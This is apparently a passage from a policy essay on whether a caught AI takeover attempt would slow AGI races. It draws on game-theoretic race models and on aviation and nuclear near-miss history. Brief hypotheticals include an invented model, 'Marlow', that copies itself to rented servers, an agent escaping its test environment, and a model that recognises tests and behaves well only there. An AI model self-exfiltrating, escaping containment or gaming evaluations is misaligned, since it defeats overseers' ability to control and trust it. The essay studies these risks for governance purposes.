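Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In this model, two states race to deploy AGI, and the leader is whichever deploys first. Its system is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, with probability π. An aligned AGI is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. A misaligned one costs each state *D*, and deployment costs the leader *I*. The expected payoffs are:

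Leader: (1 − *S*) × π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D* − *I*

Follower: *S* × π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D*

A state deploys as soon as it would rather lead than follow. The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π) × *D*, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when the state compares them. What remains is a threshold for *V*:

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*) × π).

If an AGI has a 75% chance of being aligned, a disaster costs 200, deployment costs 10 and the follower gains nothing from the leader's AGI, either state will deploy an AGI worth more than about 13. But the leader expects to gain only if the AGI is worth more than 80. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At a value of 60, for example, leading is worth −15 and following −50, so a rational state deploys even though it expects to lose. If the disaster cost 400 instead, the top of the region would rise to about 147 and the bottom would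 stay at about 13.

Tan therefore expects warning shots to have little effect. His examples are limited disasters, such as a financial crash caused by a trading program or a power cut to hospitals. These may convince people that a larger disaster would be worse than they had thought, but in the model that doesn't change the decision to deploy first. A caught attempt would be milder than any of these disasters but would be more direct evidence about misalignment.

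The algebra is correct, but it depends on a strong assumption. Tan compares leading with following and includes no outcome in which both states wait, so somebody always deploys, and the follower always faces the same risk as the leader. Waiting makes AGI safer in the model because it allows more safety research, but that doesn't help a state whose rival is about to deploy.

The two-developer game shows that Tan's cancellation depends on the rival racing. In case (b), if the rival races, a developer faces an expected loss of 50 from catastrophe whether it races or pauses, so racing is better by 30 however terrible the catastrophe would be. If the rival pauses, the developer faces an expected loss from catastrophe only if it races, so the loss doesn't cancel.

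In case (c), the loss from a catastrophe doesn't cancel out even when the rival races. Joining the race raises the risk from 25% to 40%, which adds an expected loss of 30, while the extra prize is worth only 22.5, so pausing is better by 7.5. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 400 instead of 200, pausing would be better by 37.5, so a worse disaster deters racing here. Tan's result holds when one's own restraint makes no difference to the danger. That may be true in the last weeks of a race, but a caught attempt could come years earlier, when developers still have time to influence one another.

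Tan contrasts his model with that of Abraham and colleagues, in which countries choose before the race begins. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way. This is a fair description of AI development today, but companies that keep training new models have repeated chances to stop.

### When a scare speeds up the race

Tan also considers a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Write π₁ for the chance it gives its own AGI of being aligned and π₂ for its rival's chance. If the follower gets no share, leading is better than following by

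π₁ × *V* − *I* + *D* × (π₁ − π₂).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". With the beliefs in case (d), π₁ is 99% and π₂ is 75%, so a disaster that costs 200 adds a premium of 48. That is more than the deployment cost of 10, so the state would deploy first even if its AGI had no economic value, just to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. If the state comes to believe a disaster would be twice as bad, the premium doubles. According to Tan, the heads of several leading AI companies have used this kind of reasoning to justify taking part in the race.

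A warning shot therefore accelerates the race if it makes developers think that disaster would be worse or that their rivals are more careless, without reducing confidence in their own systems. The effect of a caught attempt might differ between companies. If Marlow, the invented model that copied itself to rented servers, belongs to one developer, that developer may lose faith in its own methods and become more willing to let someone else lead. Its rival, however, has a new incentive to hurry. That incentive would disappear if both concluded that their systems were equally dangerous, which is another reason to find out whether an attempt had a cause common to both companies' systems.

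### Liability and a share of the prize

Tan thinks a warning shot could still matter if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by imposing a liability on the leader that the follower doesn't face. Liability for the catastrophe itself would be useless if nobody survived to collect, so Tan proposes that developers post a large sum before deployment, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed without independent safety certification, whether or not harm followed.

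Because only the leader can lose this money, it doesn't cancel. The value at which a state deploys becomes

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π) × *L*) / ((1 − 2*S*) × π),

where *L* is the private liability. In the example above, a liability of 40 would double the threshold from about 13 to 27. To make a state wait until deployment is worthwhile for both states together, *L* has to be twice the cost of the disaster to one of them, or 400. The reason for doubling it is that the leader's mistake harms two states.

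Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller sums would still help and that the rule is more practical for survivable disasters. The proposed rule also differs from the formula by charging the leader for skipping certification, rather than only if its AGI turns out to be misaligned. Unlike the formula, the rule would therefore deter a developer who is wrongly certain that its system is safe, provided that the certifiers can recognise a dangerous system.

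The other way is to share the prize. Tan discusses windfall clauses, agreements to redistribute the profits from AGI. In his model, the follower has to receive about 45% in the example above, and closer to half as the potential disaster gets worse. Sharing would also have a large effect in the two-developer game. If a lone racer had to split the combined payoff of 110 equally, each developer would get 55 before any catastrophe. Even at the pre-attempt risk of 1%, racing alone would then be worth about 52, less than the 60 from a joint pause. Pausing while the rival races would also be worth about 52, more than the 45 from racing too. Pausing would therefore be best whatever the rival did, even without a scare. With the beliefs in case (d), however, a developer would still race if its rival did, because racing would be worth 17.5 and pausing about −9.

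The weakness is that the winner has to keep its promise. If AGI gives one state the complete dominance that Tan assumes, the other cannot force it to share. An exchange during development may be more credible. *The IAEA Solution* examines a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. It finds that such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because each side keeps benefiting only while it complies.

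### What rivals know about each other

Rivals would also learn something about how capable the model was from a public account of a caught attempt. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) argues that this could make the race more dangerous. In its model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

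With two teams, a maximum capability of 2, and so much hostility that a rival's success seems as bad as a disaster, the formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has no reason to think it can win by taking a small extra risk. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones cut corners to compensate, but a disaster then happens only if a weak team wins. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader cuts corners if its rival is close. A leader that is 0.3 ahead has to limit its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If it is ahead by 1 or more, it can be completely safe.

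Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. The better performer is more likely to win but no longer certain to, and what they call decisiveness determines how much a small lead matters. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners barely improves a country's chance of winning, and public information makes the race safer because countries that are far apart in the race learn that they needn't compete so hard. Public information makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness is high. In one example, the switch occurs at the level of decisiveness where a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

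Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States rushed to build its own because it believed it was far behind. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. As an opposite example, they use the launch of Sputnik, which showed the United States that it had a close rival and set off the space race. These cases fit the theory well, but they are a weak test of it because they were chosen to illustrate it.

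Their model also differs from Tan's on the effect of a disaster's severity. As the average cost of a disaster rises, safety rises or stays the same. Each state chooses how careful to be, so it can reduce the risk of its own project if it wins, whereas in Tan's comparison a state can only choose who deploys. A caught attempt is therefore more likely to make developers spend extra time on safety than drop out.

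Emery-Xu and colleagues find that racers take less care if the loser's system also contributes to the danger, because each racer gets less of the benefit from its own precautions. This seems to contradict case (c), where pausing is worthwhile because the loser's system is dangerous. But a developer in case (c) can leave the race and remove its share of the danger, while everyone in their model has to compete. Whether the spread of dangerous systems encourages restraint may therefore depend on how easily a developer can stop without going bankrupt.

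How much to disclose after a caught attempt depends on the state of the race. If one developer is far ahead or progress is unpredictable, a full account should do little harm. If two developers are close and expect a small lead to decide the race, it would be better to publish what the model was trying to do but not how capable it was of doing it.

### Inspectors, staff and governments

These models all leave out institutions that could change the result. The most important is probably verification, or checking whether a rival has really paused. In case (b), verification could be enough by itself, because each developer wants to pause if it is confident the other has. In case (a), a developer would still be tempted to cheat, so verification would have to come with a threat to resume racing. If a joint pause is worth 60 to a developer, undetected cheating is worth 97, and the race that follows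 detected cheating is worth 45, then the pause can hold as long as inspectors catch more than about 71% of cheating in time.

"In time" is a demanding condition, because a developer that needs two months to finish can ignore an inspection that takes three. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a version of their game in which countries choose again every round until AGI arrives. In that version, threats of retaliation can sustain restraint, but only if countries can detect violations. The threats work best while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round.

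Tan suggests monitoring computing hardware and requiring independent safety audits. If monitoring shows that a rival is years behind, the leader can slow down without losing its lead. But a laggard that learns it is about to lose might rush out an unsafe system. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting only whether training has stopped, not how capable anyone's models are. That would provide the assurance that case (b) requires while revealing less of the information that makes close races more dangerous.

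Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of rivals holding back because of a shared danger. The Convention also shows why promises need checking. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme in closed cities that most maps didn't show.

The models also treat each developer as a single decision-maker, but its staff can leave or refuse to take part. In case (a), if enough engineers walked out on a lone racer to reduce its prize from 100 to 60, racing alone would be worth about 57, less than a joint pause. The prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt even though nobody thought AI had become more dangerous. A caught attempt might well cause such departures. But researchers bored by a pause could join the company still racing, so mobility helps only if most of those who move care about safety.

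A government can bind all the developers in its country at once, which no developer can do alone. In case (a), two developers get 45 each if they race and 60 each if a law makes both pause. A company that lobbies for such a law while it continues to train models isn't necessarily hypocritical, because it would gain from a joint pause but lose if it paused alone.

Foreign developers would remain outside the law, so governments would face the same game with each other. Abraham and colleagues assume that each country can already steer its companies. Until governments have that power, the United States and China can at best use talks to make promises on behalf of companies they don't fully control.

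## How aviation handled near-misses

Models of the AI race mostly leave out regulators that can order a company to stop. Commercial aviation has had such regulators for decades. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a type of aircraft or order repairs. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but can't impose them. Aircraft manufacturers also compete intensely, so aviation can show whether people act on a near-miss under competitive pressure, in fairly favorable conditions. If people ignore warnings there, they will probably ignore them more often in AI development, where regulators have less power and experience.

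### A cargo door that failed twice

On 12 June 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door at about 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and because no vents connected the hold to the cabin above, cabin pressure pushed the floor down into it. The control cables ran through the floor beams, and the collapse left the pilots with a jammed rudder and very stiff elevator controls. They still landed at Detroit, and all 67 people on board survived, 11 of them with minor injuries.

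The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973) explains that the door failed because an electric motor hadn't fully closed its latches. That should have kept the outside handle from closing, but a ground worker forced it shut with his knee, and tests showed that about 120 pounds of force was enough. The strain also bent the mechanism just far enough to turn off the cockpit warning light.

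Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* recounts that one of these doors had already blown off during certification tests in 1970. Three airlines had also reported latch motor failures, and 13 days before the accident the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, recommended heavier wiring. Installing it was optional, and American Airlines hadn't done so.

The investigators recognised the warning quickly. The NTSB adopted two recommendations within 11 days of the accident and issued them on 6 July. The first was to redesign the lock so that nobody could close the handle unless the locking pins were in place. The second was to put vents between the hold and the cabin. The head of the FAA, John Shaffer, replied the next day that airlines were inspecting the doors and would make the manufacturer's modifications within 300 hours. He added that complete venting might not be feasible.

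But the FAA didn't issue a binding order. According to the *DC-10 Case*, such an order would have drawn attention to the problem and helped Lockheed, which was selling a competing airliner. Shaffer instead made a "gentleman's agreement" with McDonnell Douglas, which would develop a repair and send instructions only to DC-10 owners. Rivalry gave the regulator a reason to prefer a quiet, voluntary repair, though it didn't stop anyone from repairing the door.

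Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at Convair, the subcontractor for the doors, thought the repair was inadequate but couldn't change this. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* describes a memo he wrote to his boss two weeks after the accident, warning that the door was becoming progressively less safe. He wanted Convair to press McDonnell Douglas for a better solution, but his managers felt that a contract clause on design disagreements prevented them from doing so.

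In March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 crashed outside Paris after the same kind of door failure, killing 346 people, according to MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*. The FAA then made door repairs compulsory. Its *AD 74-12-07* (1974) required changes to the wiring and markings and, on some models, a viewing port. The FAA had amended one of the orders four times by December 1975, according to its *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975).

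A binding order in 1972 would have made the Paris crash less likely, but the crash might still have happened if the FAA had required only the manufacturer's first repairs. After a caught takeover attempt, officials who feared helping a foreign rival might make a similar quiet arrangement, accepting the developer's promise to fix the problem and keeping the details out of the news.

### The 737 MAX

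Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed on 29 October 2018, killing everyone on board. A faulty sensor had led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crash was a disaster rather than a near-miss, but it was also a warning that other aircraft of the same type were in danger.

About a week later, the FAA issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to respond. It also decided that Boeing would have to redesign the software, but let the aircraft fly in the meantime. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated what happened next. In December, FAA specialists estimated that without a redesign, the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. They expected the new software by July 2019.

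The risk over those few months makes it easier to see why the FAA kept the aircraft in service. The estimate covered 4,800 aircraft over 30 years and implied about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Some 350 aircraft flying for seven months would accumulate about 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the repair was roughly 2%. A developer that expected to fix its model within months could make a similar argument after a caught attempt.

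The second crash came three months after the estimate. The estimate was probably far too low, though the crash could also have been very bad luck. It was based on the assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly if the software misfired. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

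Between the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft. In January 2019, it told the FAA that the software's differences from the older 737's didn't affect flight safety. In February, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off", and a draft FAA review found that Boeing had broken no rules. On 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. Other countries then grounded the aircraft without waiting for the FAA.

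| March 2019 | Who grounded the aircraft | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | China, followed by Indonesia and Mongolia | Told other countries that it had no data on which to act |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union's regulator, among others | Announced in the evening that it had "no basis" for a grounding |
| 13 | Canada, then the United States | Ordered the grounding at 3 p.m. |

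Britain and Australia broke with a long convention of following the FAA (Fortune, 2019). The FAA reversed its position after Boeing showed that the two flights had followed similar paths and that wreckage in Ethiopia was consistent with the software having been active. All 387 aircraft were out of service by 18 March, according to Aviation24.be's *The Boeing 737 MAX aircraft has been grounded since*.

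The grounding lasted 20 months and shifted the burden of proof to Boeing, which had to provide evidence that the aircraft was safe. Until then, the FAA had wanted evidence that it was unsafe. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency worked early on with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and review panels to identify seven safety issues that had played a role in the crashes. Boeing rebuilt the software to use two flight computers at once, and airline crews tested it in simulated failures. Experts from nine other aviation authorities also joined a review of how the FAA had originally approved the aircraft.

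The extra time also revealed problems unrelated to the crashes. Boeing found debris such as rags and tools in about half of the roughly 400 undelivered aircraft, some of it in the fuel tanks. Some wiring bundles were too close together, and the FAA refused Boeing's request to leave them that way. A long halt to an AI model could likewise allow investigators to find faults that played no part in the incident.

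Rivalry had its greatest effect before the first crash, when it influenced what pilots and regulators knew about the MCAS software. Boeing, competing with Airbus's A320neo for the same customers, promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 wouldn't need simulator training to fly the MAX. It agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots couldn't switch freely between the two models. The committee calculated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract, including aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training.

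After the second crash, competition may have made it easier for some countries to act. China and the European Union weren't grounding an aircraft from their own main manufacturers, and passengers could travel on other types. The same will be true if a country bans a foreign AI model, but the ban will do little to stop the developer from using the model in its own research. The grounding was more like withdrawing one AI model than pausing AI development, because regulators never stopped the industry, or even Boeing, from building other aircraft.

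### The warning that stayed inside one airline

In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early. NASA, summarising the NTSB's investigation, blames a chart that didn't show the altitude limits clearly and confusion over the controllers' wording.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to United's new safety programme. According to Aviation Safety magazine, United warned all its own pilots but had no good way to tell the rest of the industry. *Secret is safe*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, adds that United also told the FAA, which didn't know what to do with the information. The crew, United and possibly the FAA had recognised the danger, but nobody was responsible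 for passing the warning on. There is no sign that United kept quiet to hurt TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in April 1976, was designed to solve this problem. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the FAA chose NASA because it was separate from the bodies that investigate accidents and punish violations. A pilot, controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a description of what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the people involved, for example by replacing the airport's name with "ZZZ". If the report reveals a hazard, they can alert people who can fix it. One batch of alerts covered a faulty autopilot part in a Boeing 747 and confusing taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana.

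Pilots use the Aviation Safety Reporting System partly because they care about safety and partly because a report can protect them from an FAA penalty. Often the only people who know about a mistake are those who made it, and they have little reason to report it if the likely result is a suspended licence. The FAA gives up some opportunities to punish them to get information it would otherwise never receive. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* reports that submissions rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, most of them from pilots. This increase shows that pilots trusted the system, but it doesn't measure how many crashes the system prevented.

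Sharing warnings in this way works well in aviation because airlines lose little by doing it. They can correct a chart without cancelling a flight, and competitors gain little from reading about the error. But a report about an AI agent that escaped its test environment might reveal a developer's methods or the abilities of an unreleased model. Removing names would also hide less, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess the company. Engineers at AI companies may also fear their employers more than regulators, so an AI reporting system would probably need to protect their jobs as well as give them immunity from official penalties.

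### Which near-misses airlines learn from

Such a system helps only if people take the reports seriously. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, used records from 1990 to 2007 to test whether American airlines became safer after accidents and near-misses, allowing for lasting differences between airlines. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but they improved after near-misses only when the danger was obvious.

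Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before. They paid less attention when an aircraft rolled along a runway when it should have been stationary, because that hadn't yet led to an accident. The researchers advised airlines to look again at events they once considered unacceptable but now see often. Getting used to such events also contributed to the loss of Challenger. Peter Madsen stressed that airlines still pay more attention to near-misses than any other industry does, which makes the uneven attention more worrying.

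Two of the researchers, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University, had already studied near-misses in experiments. In one, participants assessed the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made questionable decisions. They judged him about as favourably when luck saved the mission as when nothing went wrong, and more harshly when the mission failed. In another, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover when a dust storm might damage it. Those who had heard about earlier narrow escapes were more willing to take the risk. They apparently treated the escapes as evidence of safety, although luck had played a large part.

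In later experiments, people became more careful when a near-miss was described as a disaster that almost happened, and less careful when it was described as one that didn't. Most of the choices were hypothetical, but the airline records suggest something similar. After a caught takeover attempt, "our staff stopped the model within an hour" and "the model failed because a rented disk was full" could both be accurate, but the first would probably make people less cautious.

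If an AI takeover attempt were caught, the model's notes could make the danger obvious, which should help people learn from it. But airlines learned best from near-misses they could connect to accidents they already knew about, and no AI takeover has ever happened.

### Can AI developers find the cause?

If Anyone Builds It objects that aviation and spaceflight learn from failures because engineers understand their machines. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line and found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. The book argues that AI developers instead retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

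The DC-10 investigation supports this contrast. Investigators measured how far each latch was from closing and reproduced the problem, so they could recommend a lock that would make the failure physically impossible. Investigators of an AI incident can read a model's written reasoning, but this may not reveal how training produced the behaviour. They can't identify a part to replace and then inspect the same part in every other model.

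However, the DC-10 also shows that knowing the cause isn't enough to prevent another accident. The NTSB had identified the cause and proposed a good remedy almost two years before the Paris crash. Regulators can also stop an activity before they fully understand what went wrong. Canada, China and many others grounded the 737 MAX within three days of the second crash, and the FAA allowed the aircraft to return while the investigation in Ethiopia was still open.

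Crash investigators can't repeat a fatal flight, but AI developers can put thousands of copies of a model in the same situation and count how often they misbehave. If the rate falls from 10% to zero after retraining, that is useful evidence even if nobody knows why it fell. But a model might recognise the test and behave well only there, a problem investigators don't face with aircraft parts. The results may also be weak evidence about the next model, which could have different abilities and aims.

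Not knowing the cause may matter most when a developer wants to end a pause. Boeing could change specific software and show regulators how the new version behaved when a sensor failed. An AI developer that couldn't explain a takeover attempt would have to either stay paused indefinitely or resume because its tests looked good. Competition would push it to resume, and outsiders would have no independent way to tell whether the tests had missed the problem.

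## How nuclear near-misses were handled

The Cold War arms race is a closer parallel to an AI race between states than competition between airlines is. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would attack if it held back, while an airline that grounds its aircraft faces no such threat. Companies that ran civil nuclear power stations mostly sold electricity in separate regions and gained little when another company had to shut down. Comparing how near-misses were handled with weapons and at power stations gives some idea of how much rivalry limits the response.

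The comparison depends on the difference between making a contest safer and ending it. A safer contest has a lower chance of an accident, but both sides compete as before. The contest ends when they stop seeking what they were competing for, and limiting how much of it they can have is a step in that direction. If one side could adopt a measure alone without falling behind, the measure probably makes the contest safer rather than bringing it closer to an end. For example, a country can put better locks on its bombs without waiting for its rival, but it will hesitate to scrap half of them while its rival keeps building. After a caught takeover attempt, closer monitoring of AI agents would make the contest safer, whereas a limit on how fast developers train more capable models would slow it.

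### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, four of them from that autumn.

Much of the danger came from people far from either leader. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) describes four Soviet submarines that reached the Atlantic in the week the blockade began and could launch a nuclear attack without orders from Moscow. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force one of them to the surface. According to a crew member's later account, the captain wanted to prepare his nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped dissuade him. In November, a British intelligence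 officer in Moscow received a coded signal warning of an imminent Soviet attack. He ignored it, guessing correctly that the Soviets had arrested the spy who was supposed to send it.

Two nights before the submarine incident, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear. The wrong alarm went off in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them on the runway. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected cases like this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified archives, according to Princeton University Press.

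President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both knew that the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them close to disaster. They also knew that slow communication had made the crisis worse. American officials had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. In August, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

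The treaty drew heavily on work done before the crisis. Governments had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, partly because of public anger about radioactive fallout, and the United States and Britain had proposed a draft partial ban two months before the crisis. The treaty still allowed underground tests, because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections were needed to detect cheating. The United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it.

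Neither measure stopped the arms race. The table gives the number of warheads in each military stockpile. The American figures are official and the Soviet and Russian ones are outside estimates.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 25,500 | 3,300 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | 8,300 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,000 |
| 2020 | 3,750 | 4,300 |

The American nuclear stockpile peaked in 1967 and then shrank as the armed forces retired older short-range weapons, but the number of warheads on long-range missiles and bombers kept growing into the 1980s. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers, but both then put more warheads on each missile.

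The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew twelvefold in the 24 years after the Cuban missile crisis. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, but Soviet leaders also remembered that they had backed down from a position of weakness. The diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American official that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again. The crisis gave both governments a reason to communicate better, but it also gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more weapons.

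### Armed bombers in the air

From the late 1950s, American B-52s carrying nuclear bombs flew around the clock so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them all on the ground. The US Air Force called this airborne alert. Air Force Magazine (2011) reports that crews had flown more than 6,000 of these missions by early 1961, and that at times 12 armed bombers were in the air at once.

In January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and lost two nuclear bombs. Neither exploded, but the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons* records that crews dug 50 feet into waterlogged farmland without recovering all the uranium. The Air Force continued the alert flights. In January 1966, another B-52 collided with its refuelling aircraft over the Spanish village of Palomares. Conventional explosives in two of its bombs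 went off and spread plutonium, and another bomb sank in the Mediterranean, where searchers eventually found it. The Air Force then reduced the number of alert flights but did not end them.

In January 1968, another B-52 crashed near Thule air base in Greenland, and its four bombs broke up and scattered radioactive debris. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States ended airborne alert the next day.

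Accidents were only one of the reasons the United States ended the flights. The Department of Defense also cites their rising cost and the fact that the country now had missiles that could survive a first strike and respond quickly. Unredacted (2013), the blog of the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, adds that senior defence officials had been trying to end the programme for several years and that the Thule accident finally gave them the opportunity. This is close to what Kingdon's account of policy windows predicts. Ending the flights also passes the test for a measure that a country can adopt alone, because the missiles had made the flights less necessary. The United States didn't ask the Soviet Union for anything in return, and it kept other bombers armed and ready on the ground until 1991.

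Countries outside the contest wanted firmer limits. Spain told the United States that resuming nuclear flights over its territory was "out of the question". Denmark, which governs Greenland, insisted that the United States consult it before flying or storing nuclear weapons there.

Most accidents changed much less. In 1958, a B-47 bomber carrying a nuclear weapon burned for seven hours at an overseas base after a wheel casting failed. The Air Force temporarily suspended exercise alerts and checked the wheels of its other B-47s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* counts 25 accidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons from 1950 to January 1968. According to an official history of weapons safety written in 1986 and quoted by the National Security Archive, officials could not claim that they took every possible precaution because of the "perceived need" to keep weapons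 assembled and ready for combat.

### The false alarms of 1979 to 1983

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, produced several false alarms in 1979 and 1980. The Soviet warning system produced an equally dangerous one in 1983.

| Date | What the system reported | Cause | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | One missile launched from a submarine off Oregon | A radar had picked up part of a rocket falling out of orbit | Officers held an emergency conference call |
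| 9 November 1979 | 1,400 Soviet missiles | Software simulating an attack had got into the live display | Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him |
| 3 June 1980 | Two submarine-launched missiles, then many more | A faulty 46-cent chip had replaced zeros with twos | American bomber crews started their engines |
| 6 June 1980 | Soviet land-based missiles | Engineers had reproduced the fault while looking for it | Bomber crews started their engines again |
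| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | A Soviet satellite had probably mistaken reflected sunlight for launches | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm |

NORAD's repairs were sensible. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, report that it installed a display of the messages it was sending to other command posts, which it previously couldn't see. NORAD had also been testing its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. It changed the format so that a single faulty chip could no longer turn a test message into an attack warning. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, had told its duty officer to alert crews at any sign of a missile attack. Now he usually had to check NORAD's report against data straight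 from the satellites and radars before alerting them.

NORAD also got a separate computer centre for testing. It had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm, but officials had refused for lack of money. After the alarms, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months came through in less than two months.

The rest of the system improved much more slowly. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, blamed poor management and unsuitable computers. GAO told Congress that the Air Force had accepted a deficient system in September 1979, only weeks before the first of these alarms. In 1985, GAO found that false events were still occurring. *Attack Warning*, a 1989 GAO report, found that none of the five modernisation programmes had a working phase after almost eight years. Urgent attention had produced one computer centre quickly but didn't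 last long enough to replace the whole system.

The press learned about the November alarm within days, but not all the details. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), sources told *The New York Times* that the warning hadn't been urgent enough to notify top officials. The Archive says, however, that a military aide had woken Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, and told him that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when the aide phoned again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Lewis and colleagues date these calls to June 1980, in which case the newspaper's sources may have been telling the truth.

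Rivalry made it harder for the American and Soviet governments to discuss the danger. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter in a secret message that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply was insulting. He said that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. But the United States was trying to persuade its European allies to accept new nuclear missiles, and officials worried that Moscow would use the incident to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons.

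The alarms also changed little about how quickly either side could launch. Lewis and colleagues note that NORAD tightened its standards of evidence in 1980. But from the late 1970s, American war plans included an option to launch missiles while an attack was still under way, and the nuclear expert Bruce Blair thought this weakened the existing safeguards. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that could let a few officers in a bunker launch Soviet missiles if they had lost contact with their leaders. Decades later, Sagan still argued in *On the Brink* that no sensible goal required the United States to keep more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger.

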